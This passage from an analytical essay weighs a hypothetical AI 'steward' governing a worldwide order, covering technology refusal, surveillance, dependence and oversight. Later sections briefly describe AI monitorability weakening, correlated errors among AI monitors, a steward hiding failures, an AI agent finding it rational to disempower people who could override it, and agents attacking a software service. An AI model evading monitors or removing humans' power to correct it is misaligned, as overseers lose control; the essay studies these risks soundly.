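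A steward could also run different systems in different regions. Suppose that any system has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that ruins the society using it. If the whole order uses one system, the chance of total ruin is 5 per cent. If five regions use five systems with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one region is ruined is 23 per cent. The average number of people harmed is the same, so using different systems makes the order as a whole safer but disasters in parts of it more frequent.

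Regional variety also duplicates work and makes it harder for regions to help one another. Eastern Japan uses electricity at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60 because they bought equipment from different countries in the 1890s. After the earthquake of March 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two grids could carry only about 1,000 megawatts, a small fraction of what Tokyo had lost.

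Developing technologies separately can also keep each team from learning what the others know. Conesa argues that a single joint team was defensible for the National Aero-Space Plane because all the possible designs needed the same basic research and expensive test facilities. A steward could easily share results between regions, but the more their engineers learned from one another, the more likely they would be to make the same mistakes. People would also compare systems and move to the region whose system looked best. The steward would then have to let the variety disappear or keep some people in places they wanted to leave.

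Expiry dates would shift the burden from those who want to stop a technology to those who want to continue it. Under European Union rules adopted in 2009, the first approval of a pesticide ingredient normally lasts no more than ten years, and the maker must apply to renew it. A steward could apply the same rule to almost everything. The drawbacks are repeated reviews and less investment, since few people would build a factory to last forty years on a ten-year licence. De Jong warns that flexibility often amounts to periodic evaluation without much ability to adapt. An expiry date does little good if everybody knows the steward will have to renew the licence because no replacement is ready.

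Expiry can harm people who have come to depend on a device. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped repairing and improving its retinal implants, which gave some blind people limited sight. More than 350 people had the implants. A fair expiry rule would have to let existing users keep using a device, which would weaken the rule, or provide them with something at least as good.

Recall mechanisms act faster than expiry dates. A steward could require every machine to have a remote off switch and keep a record of where each one was. But a thief or a faulty copy of the steward could use the same switches to shut down hospitals and water supplies. Exempting essential machines would reduce that danger, but the steward then couldn't recall the machines people depend on most. The records would also show where people were and what they owned.

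The steward could also reserve resources for reversal. If removing a technology in thirty years will cost £1 billion, and savings earn 2 per cent a year after inflation, the order has to set aside about £550 million now, which it cannot spend on schools or medicine. The estimate may be far too low. In the data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, projects to store nuclear waste cost 3.33 times their estimates on average, so a reserve based on the estimate would have covered less than a third of the bill. Money is also not enough if the whole order has to rebuild at once, because there may be too few engineers and factories to hire. The steward would have to keep some engineers and factories partly idle so that they are available.

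None of these measures would reliably work for an organism that breeds in the wild. It crosses regional borders, and an expired licence does not stop it from breeding. Biologists might make the organism sterile so that it dies out, but if sterility failed in one insect in a million, a release of a billion would include about a thousand fertile ones. Long-lived gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so no region can contain or recover them. Copies of a dangerous program, or of instructions for making a weapon, can survive in private hands after the steward has deleted every copy it can find.

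De Jong uses quantum computing to show the limits of flexible design, because a large quantum computer could undermine current security protocols just by working as intended. New encryption can protect later messages, but not old ones that somebody has already copied and stored. A single machine in one region could read them, and switching it off afterwards would not make them secret again.

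## Refusing to innovate

A steward could refuse to let anyone develop inventions that it could never withdraw. It could also refuse far more than that, and the resulting loss depends on how much it refuses.

A *full halt* would end all invention. A *selective ban* stops only named technologies, as governments did with biological weapons in 1972. A *pause* stops a technology until a certain date or until it meets a condition, such as passing a safety test. *Differential technological development* slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, and it may do this without stopping any technology.

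Nick Bostrom proposed differential development in 2002. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people will eventually invent everything they can. A fast way of making vaccines is much more useful if it arrives five years before an engineered virus than five years after. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues sorted protective technologies by how they reduce risk. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as catalytic converters did for cars. Others defend people against its effects, as vaccines do. A third group, substitutes, provides the same benefit with less danger, as alcohol might have done in place of lead in petrol.

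Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political element to the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted to speed up defensive technologies, especially those that let people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge. A steward could speed up defensive technologies, but its own existence conflicts with the aim of putting no one in charge.

### The vulnerable world

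Bostrom makes the best-known argument for restraint in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

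His main example is an alternative history in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people alive today would have both the desire and, in that history, the means.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.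 He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

A blog post replying to Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in how much damage small groups can do. He rated an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon about equal on an index of lethality per dollar. This is a fair reason not to predict disaster by extrapolation, but it is weak evidence against a black ball, because a black ball would be a sudden break with the trend.

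Bostrom's argument supports having a steward more than it supports having the steward refuse technologies. The case for refusal depends on the source of the danger. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that make mass destruction easy for individuals, those that reward a powerful state for striking first, and those that tempt millions of people into small acts that together cause ruin. A steward with worldwide authority could prevent most first strikes and ruinous small acts, and with enough surveillance it could stop many individuals too. Bostrom concludes that very effective policing and global governance would make it safe to continue development in most cases, even if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

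Bostrom also describes hidden dangers, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. In this case, everybody cooperates and weighs the evidence but wrongly decides that the benefits exceed the risks. Neither authority nor a selective ban would help, because nobody would see a reason to impose a ban. Only a full halt to technological development would reliably prevent such a disaster, and Bostrom calls that option "exceedingly unpromising". He counts ideas and ways of organising people as technologies, so a full halt would require an end to nearly all inventive activity. He also classes permanent stagnation itself as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

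### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and warlords used them in large numbers in their civil wars. The essayist Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then deliberately returned to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, required gunmakers to hold licences and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought that the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. He offered Japan as proof that a society can turn back from an advanced technology.

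Historians of Japan dispute much of this. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, and that the authorities regulated these guns but did not ban them. Lords also kept arsenals. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, after which the country had no major war for over two centuries. On this reading, the Japanese never renounced guns, but stopped improving them because they had nobody to fight.

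Howell's account is better supported, and it makes Japan a weaker precedent. It suggests that a government can easily hold back a technology that few people want to develop, but we can infer little from this about whether a government could hold back a cure for ageing or a device that lets people share moods.

The two accounts do not differ on how the arrangement ended. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had nothing to match them and signed a treaty the next year. Rival lords bought modern rifles abroad and overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

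A worldwide order would have no foreign navies to fear. *AGI and Lock-in* names alien civilisations as the main exception, because they could already be more powerful at first contact. An order that had stopped inventing would be less prepared to meet them. The chance of contact may be tiny in any given century, but an order meant to last millions of years has to consider it.

### How the Amish decide

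The Amish, a group of Christian communities with about 400,000 members, mostly in the United States, judge a technology by its likely effect on the community. Each congregation of a few dozen families follows a set of largely unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*, which members review twice a year. Around 1910, leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes, partly because people might stop visiting one another. Later they let neighbours share a telephone in a small hut outdoors. Members may ride in cars but not own them, because car owners could easily live and work far apart. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air rather than electricity from the public grid. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes such rules in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) as bargains between tradition and modern life.

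Congregations often let a few members try a device while the others watch, and can tell the users to give it up. This resembles the corrigible decision-making that Collingridge recommended. Horses and other older technologies remain in daily use, so going back is fairly easy.

However, much of the method's success depends on the outside world. The Amish could see what cars and televisions did to other Americans before deciding whether to accept them, so they had less need to predict the effects. Outsiders also run the hospitals they use, build the roads and manufacture the diesel engines. People who dislike the rules can leave, and each young adult chooses whether to join the church. A worldwide order would have no neighbours to learn from and nowhere for dissenters to go. The steward could let one region adopt a technology first, but that would be a staged rollout and would have the same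 limits as any other.

### What a selective ban requires the steward to know

Bostrom cites Collingridge when he admits that differential development is hard to carry out. If the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise, nobody can choose which to leave in the urn. Differential development makes sense only if the balls have different textures that give some clue to their colour.

People already understand the dangers of some technologies. For example, Bostrom advises against research on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium in smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify making nuclear bombs easier to build. He also warns against bioweapons, and against speeding up DNA synthesis machines without careful thought.

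A preference for protective technologies can backfire. Manufacturers adopted CFCs around 1930 because earlier refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were safer by every test anyone thought to run, so a steward practising differential development at the time would probably have accelerated them.

Suppose that people propose a thousand technologies, ten of which would be disastrous. The steward's screening catches 90 per cent of the disastrous ones and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the others, so on average it bans nine disastrous technologies and about fifty harmless ones. The chance that it catches all ten disastrous ones is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the steward would have to catch each disastrous technology with a probability of 99.5 per cent, and without better forecasting it could do this only by banning many more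 harmless ones.

Mistaken bans are also harder to discover than mistaken approvals. If the steward approves a harmful technology, people will eventually suffer and may find out why, but nobody sees what they have missed when it bans a good one. In Collingridge's terms, a ban has a low control cost because the steward can usually lift it, but the steward gets almost no evidence that it should. It could catch some errors by reviewing its bans whenever knowledge improved in a related field, but it would still lack the experience that comes only from using the technology.

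Bans can also stop research they don't target. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses the mathematician John von Neumann's opposition to prohibiting technology, which he thought contrary to the ethos of the industrial age. An order under a steward might have a different ethos, but von Neumann also held that invention is hardly separable from the science beneath it, and that would still be true. In Bostrom's alternative history, a government that wanted to keep the easy bomb secret would have to close university physics departments, which would end all of physicists' other research as well. Von Neumann advised muddling through. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* replies that even a few years of differential development could be valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon.

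Somebody has to study a technology to decide where a ban on it should begin and end. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. In Bostrom's version, where nuclear bombs are easy to make, Szilard either hides his reasons and persuades few people, or explains them and spreads the secret. A public ban would not solve this, because physicists barred from their field would wonder why, and some would work it out.

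A steward could do the research itself and then forbid everyone else to repeat it, without having to persuade anyone. It alone would hold the knowledge, as with dangerous discoveries made inside its simulations, and citizens could not check whether a ban protected them or only the steward. If the steward stopped its own research early to avoid this, it would be banning technologies it did not understand. Selective refusal therefore requires much of the foresight whose absence creates the dilemma, and acquiring that foresight would also give the steward a monopoly on the knowledge.

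### The dangers that remain during a halt

Halting all innovation avoids the problem of choosing which technologies to allow, and it makes a social order easier to keep stable. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, complete stagnation would largely remove the need for AI systems to keep learning, and with it the chance that learning changes their values. But society would still face its existing dangers.

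Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write *δ* for the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that humanity brings about an existential catastrophe. The probability that civilisation never suffers one is

*S* = exp(−∫₀^∞ *δ* d*t*).

*S* is above zero only if *δ* falls towards zero fast enough for the integral to be finite. If technology stops at a level where *δ* is positive, the hazard stays at that level and *S* is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again, and if this happened enough times, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe. The example fits a society that repeatedly collapses and regrows more closely than one that deliberately stays at 1924, but the formula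 applies to both.

Whether refusing to innovate is safer can depend on the time horizon. Suppose an order that stops innovating has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed each year, perhaps by weapons it already has. One more technology would reduce that annual risk to 1 in a million, but introducing it has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the order.

| Years from now | Chance of survival if the order halts | Chance of survival if it adopts |
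|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 94.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 34.9% |

Halting is safer for about the first 518 years (−ln(0.95)/(0.0001 − 0.000001) ≈ 518). An order that plans over millennia should therefore accept the technology, even though a government that plans over decades would refuse it.

The result changes if the halted world is very safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural events, such as asteroid strikes, is below 1 in 870,000. If the order had already eliminated every danger it created, a technology that removed all natural risk would take about 45,000 years to offset a one-off risk of 5 per cent.

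The order could also wait and adopt later. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares a continuing background risk with a one-off risk that falls as safety research proceeds. The steward should keep waiting as long as another year of research reduces the one-off risk by more than the background risk for that year. If research removes 2 per cent of the remaining one-off risk each year, the steward in the example above should wait about 115 years, by which time the one-off risk has fallen to about half a per cent. The steward's chance of getting through both the wait and the adoption is then 98.4 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for adopting at once. A long pause therefore does better here than either immediate adoption or a permanent halt. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes as surprising how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

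Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further, concluding that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In their basic model, civilisation passes through a fixed series of technological levels, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous one. They add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so risk may first rise and then fall as technology advances.

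The conclusion is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. A halt can then lower the risk by preventing later experiments. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage on this case: the growth rate that minimises risk may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the revised version of the paper, describes the safest growth rate as typically positive and possibly high.

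Critics have attacked Aschenbrenner's earlier, 2020 version of the model. In a discussion reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter repeats Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world, balancing consumption against danger. That assumption is a serious fault in a model of today's rival states, but it describes an order with a steward fairly accurately. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* finds the conclusions "not very robust" because they depend on one simple equation for the hazard rate.

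Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their basic result holds only if progress speeds up evenly. Suppose dangerous capabilities grow as (1 + *t*)^*k* while separate safety measures, which nobody can speed up, divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)². The total risk is finite if *k* is below 1 and infinite otherwise, so speeding up only the dangerous capabilities can make an avoidable catastrophe certain. This is an argument for differential development over both a halt and general acceleration, provided the steward can tell the dangerous capabilities from the safety measures.

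A halt may not keep conditions as they are. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so if a society stopped developing new ones, those it had would gradually stop working. Mines run out, and extracting the next deposit often requires a new technique. A society would have to halt at a level of technology it could sustain indefinitely, and no society has reached a sustainable level that also supports modern medicine.

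A stagnant order might never be able to leave the Earth. This danger is real but remote, because the planet will probably stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. It is an argument against halting innovation permanently, but hardly against halting it for a million years.

### What delay costs the people who wait

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. The group of galaxies around our own contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity would forgo about 10²³ lives by delaying a century, or more than 10¹³ for every second. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

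Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some centuries loses only a minute fraction of what they could support, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a pause of 10,000 years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. A permanent halt, however, would lose the entire future that a pause is meant to protect.

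The argument depends on counting the lives of people who may never exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) redid the calculation for people already alive. About 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligent AI might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares developing one to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

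People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everybody, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

Waiting for safety research lowers the risk, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay is

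*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is 3.2 years. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, a delay of 15 months is enough. If it removes only 1 per cent, waiting gains so little that the model favours an immediate launch.

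In the 3.2-year case, the chance of killing everyone is still 9.8 per cent at launch. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* would justify a delay of nearly 100 million years to remove that risk. The two papers are consistent because they count different people.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also says in his preface to the online version that he had planned to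 analyse the risk to humanity's whole future but left that for later work.

The critics are right that the calculation cannot settle the matter, especially for an order that exists for the sake of the distant future. But a steward that considered only the distant future could keep delaying a life-saving technology while each generation died without it. A partial answer is to treat people differently according to what they stand to lose. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have reason to prefer earlier launch dates. If a treatment for ageing can harm only the person who takes it, the steward could offer it first to volunteers who would otherwise die soon. This approach would not work for a superintelligent AI or anything else that puts everybody at risk.

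In the 2026 paper, Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system exists and before its makers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that point. This is encouraging for Collingridge's dilemma, because knowledge has increased by then but entrenchment has not begun. However, such a pause does little about harms that appear only in wide use.

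A steward may find it harder to end a pause than to begin one. When a leading company pauses, its competitors eventually catch up and the pause ends. Bostrom warns that under a single dominant actor, delay could continue indefinitely. If the people deciding are always healthy and have decades to live, they will always prefer to wait a little longer, and others with the same preference will replace them before the wait is over. An immortal steward has even less reason to hurry. It could commit in advance to lifting a pause when a stated condition is met, but it would still judge whether the condition had been met.

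### What it takes to enforce a refusal

A ban is easier to enforce when the forbidden activity is easier to see. Enriching uranium takes large plants, so inspectors can monitor those without monitoring most people. Biological weapons are harder to police, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them. A halt to all innovation would be the hardest to enforce, because anyone might have a new idea.

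Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear round the neck to stop individuals from using technology to kill millions. Its cameras and microphones would continuously send recordings to AI systems, which would alert an officer to suspicious activity. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, slightly over 1 per cent of output at market exchange rates and slightly under it after adjusting for price differences between countries. Bostrom thinks that savings on police, courts and prisons could exceed the cost.

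*AGI and Lock-in* also expects surveillance to be cheap for an institution that dominates the world. The institution might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or settling space beyond its reach. That is much less than it would need to enforce a ban on all invention, but it would still remove the last way for people to leave and live under different rules.

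The greater drawbacks are political. Bostrom points out that universal surveillance could make people more timid and help followers of a dominant ideology suppress unusual ways of living. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, the experiments that would reveal a better alternative might never happen. He suggests designing the surveillance system so that it operates only when several independent parties agree and shows officials only what they need to know. He doesn't claim to know how likely these safeguards are to work.

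A reliable system of universal surveillance would take years to build, but somebody might explain how to kill millions with a laboratory's result a week after it was published. Bostrom therefore argues that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention it guards against. It could stay switched off until needed, but he accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle. To enforce its refusals, the steward would have to adopt a sweeping technology before anyone knew its full effects, and might be unable to withdraw it.

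## Who corrects the steward

The steward is itself a sweeping technology. The order would have to give it authority before anyone had seen it govern for a century, and by the end of that century the order might be unable to do without it.

People could test a steward in stages, first as an adviser and then as the government of a single island. This would reveal many faults. But good behaviour while people can still switch a system off is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. A trial on an island that can get help from the mainland also cannot show what happens when a whole society depends on the system.

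Once in charge, the steward would also run every other way out of the dilemma: it would build the simulations, analyse the trials, judge which technologies are easy enough to withdraw and choose which to refuse. A single mistaken belief, for example about human health, could cause errors in all of these tasks. The steward would be among the worst technologies a society could adopt by Collingridge's measures of correctability, because there would be only one steward and everything else would rely on it.

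### The same problem in AI policy now

Governments already face a smaller version of this problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more starkly about waiting, saying that sudden leaps in capability could "make mitigation impossible".

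Collingridge worried that early control would lack justification. The evidence dilemma adds that early control can itself become entrenched. A steward adopted in a hurry to deal with another dangerous technology would be an extreme case.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a partial answer. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe, and accepts that some precautions will prove unnecessary or even counterproductive. It puts off work on certain other risks until more evidence arrives. This delay is reasonable partly because the paper expects AI capabilities to grow without large jumps, as long as the inputs to AI also grow steadily. However, a steward's authority could still grow suddenly, since a parliament could hand over its decisions in an afternoon.

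AI systems are also becoming harder to check. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026 the institute's researchers reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the reasoning that models write down as they work, although its measures are imperfect proxies. Researchers may find better methods, but an order can't assume that a more capable steward will be easier to check, and it may have to choose between a more capable system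 and one that people can follow.

### How an order comes to depend on its steward

People may lose skills that they stop using. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

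A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after stopping, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI but showed no clear lasting benefit after they stopped using it.

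A few months of AI help may or may not dull an expert's skill, but over generations the greater danger is that nobody learns the skill. If careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread and training stops, half the people who could do the work unaided will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. Training may stop before the machine is ready, because people who expect AI to take over a task have little reason to spend years learning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it makes the AI more necessary.

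People also check a system less carefully when they trust it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. People would think well of a steward with an excellent record, and checking its work would take enormous effort.

As institutions adapt, people may lose bargaining power as well as skill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need their labour and thought. That need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI does nearly all the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and culture,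 which weakens people's ability to resist. People might remain comfortable and still have no say in what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. It can happen without any AI system seizing power, and they think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Competition drives most human disempowerment, because firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may no longer express human values even though humans are still involved. A dominant steward would have no competitors, so it could keep people in responsible jobs. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent constrained to protect human welfare could still find it rational to disempower people, because it would count their power to override it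 as a disadvantage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse them. He expects the path of AI to branch, and thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict. His objection is convincing for the next few decades, while strikes and elections still work, but less convincing for a society that has relied on a steward for two centuries, because a strike hurts a state only if the state needs the strikers. Resistance is most effective early, before anyone can see the harm that dependence will do, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to resistance too.

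Confining the steward to advice might only slow the process. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person and an AI system that can only talk. In the model, *ε* is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and following it today raises *ε* tomorrow. If, for illustration, *ε* starts at 10 per cent and grows by 0.2*ε*(1 − *ε*) each year, it passes 50 per cent in the twelfth year and 90 per cent in the twenty-second, even though the person could have ignored any piece of advice.

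Finally, evidence that a system is failing may have to come from the system itself. From 1999 the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, prosecutors treated its figures as proof, and courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it, and the accused could rarely get the technical records that might have provided that reason. The magazine *Computer Weekly* first exposed the pattern in 2009. More than 500 branch managers later sued together, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because it had no replacement ready.

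A steward would hold the hospital records as well as the accounts. A fault in how it judged people's health would also affect how it read the records, so it could hide a failure without lying. Horizon's victims eventually succeeded because they could turn to journalists, lawyers and a court that did not depend on Horizon.

### Critics with power of their own

Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even a benevolent dictator can't easily find out whether a policy is working, because authoritarian rule discourages complaints. He also thought that philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. Saying that the steward will be aligned doesn't answer Popper's question, because it is a claim about who will rule.

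In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how many critics with narrow interests could do better than one planner with a view of everything. In his account, unions, farmers, doctors and ministries each defend their own concerns and bargain with the others. None has to understand the whole, because each watches for harms the rest would overlook. Collingridge drew on Lindblom in his later work, which helps explain why he wanted each group to have a veto.

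Genus and Stirling think that writers on responsible innovation have neglected this side of Collingridge. Those writers often ask innovators to reflect on their own values and purposes, but Genus and Stirling reply that this reflection also has to be public and shared among many people. They warn that organisers can reinforce choices they have already made by deciding whom to invite to a consultation. A steward might likewise consult every citizen every day and still set all the questions. Genus and Stirling also argue that innovators have to answer for their present motives as well as for past harms. Scrutiny of motives is especially important for a steward, since the harms may appear only when it is too late to replace it.

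Outsiders already find incidents that insiders have not reported. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that independent researchers discovered an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software service, months after it happened.

Dispersed power has its own failures. The children who breathed lead had no organisation to bargain for them, and Lindblom himself argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in such bargaining. Vetoes also take time, and a society might want a steward because an engineered epidemic would leave no time to negotiate.

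An order could design the vetoes with this in mind. Critics could stop the steward from approving a technology or extending its own powers, but the steward could halt anything immediately in an emergency. The halt would expire unless the critics renewed it. The critics would sometimes have to decide without the steward's full reasons, because it would keep dangerous knowledge secret.

To do this well, the critics would need laboratories, hospitals and records that the steward does not control, and people skilled enough to use them. The order would be paying for worse versions of services the steward already provides, which would be hard to defend in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

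### A steward that checks itself

The easier option is to build the criticism into the steward. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such an institution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on *AGI and Lock-in*. A dominant power writes a constitution and aligns an AGI to enforce it. The AGI either runs the country or settles disputes for AI police and soldiers that obey the constitution. Stored copies of the original AGI check that later versions have kept its goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

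He adds that rulers who could design the preferences of new citizens would not need to watch them, because nobody would want to rebel. Nobody would want to complain either, so the order would lose its outside critics without silencing them.

Reloading the original AGI would catch a later system that had drifted from its goals, but not a mistake in the original. If the first AGI trusted a certain kind of evidence too much, the restored copy would too, even when examining new data.

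Internal critics would still have great advantages over human ones. They could follow arguments that no person can and examine every decision instead of a sample. The steward could train some of them on different data and reward them for finding faults. Developers already do something similar. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), they typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

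How much such critics add depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that 11 copies vote on whether a technology is safe, and that each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are wrong together is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(11−*k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.0003,

or about one decision in 3,400.

Now let half of each copy's errors come from a blind spot that they all share. On 5 per cent of questions, it misleads every copy at once. On the others, each copy errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

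0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.05,

or one decision in 20. Adding a million more copies would not improve this, because voting removes only the errors that copies make separately.

Critics tend to err on the same cases even when they are not copies of one another. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs for the same task. Most of the programs were very reliable, but over a million tests they failed together far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

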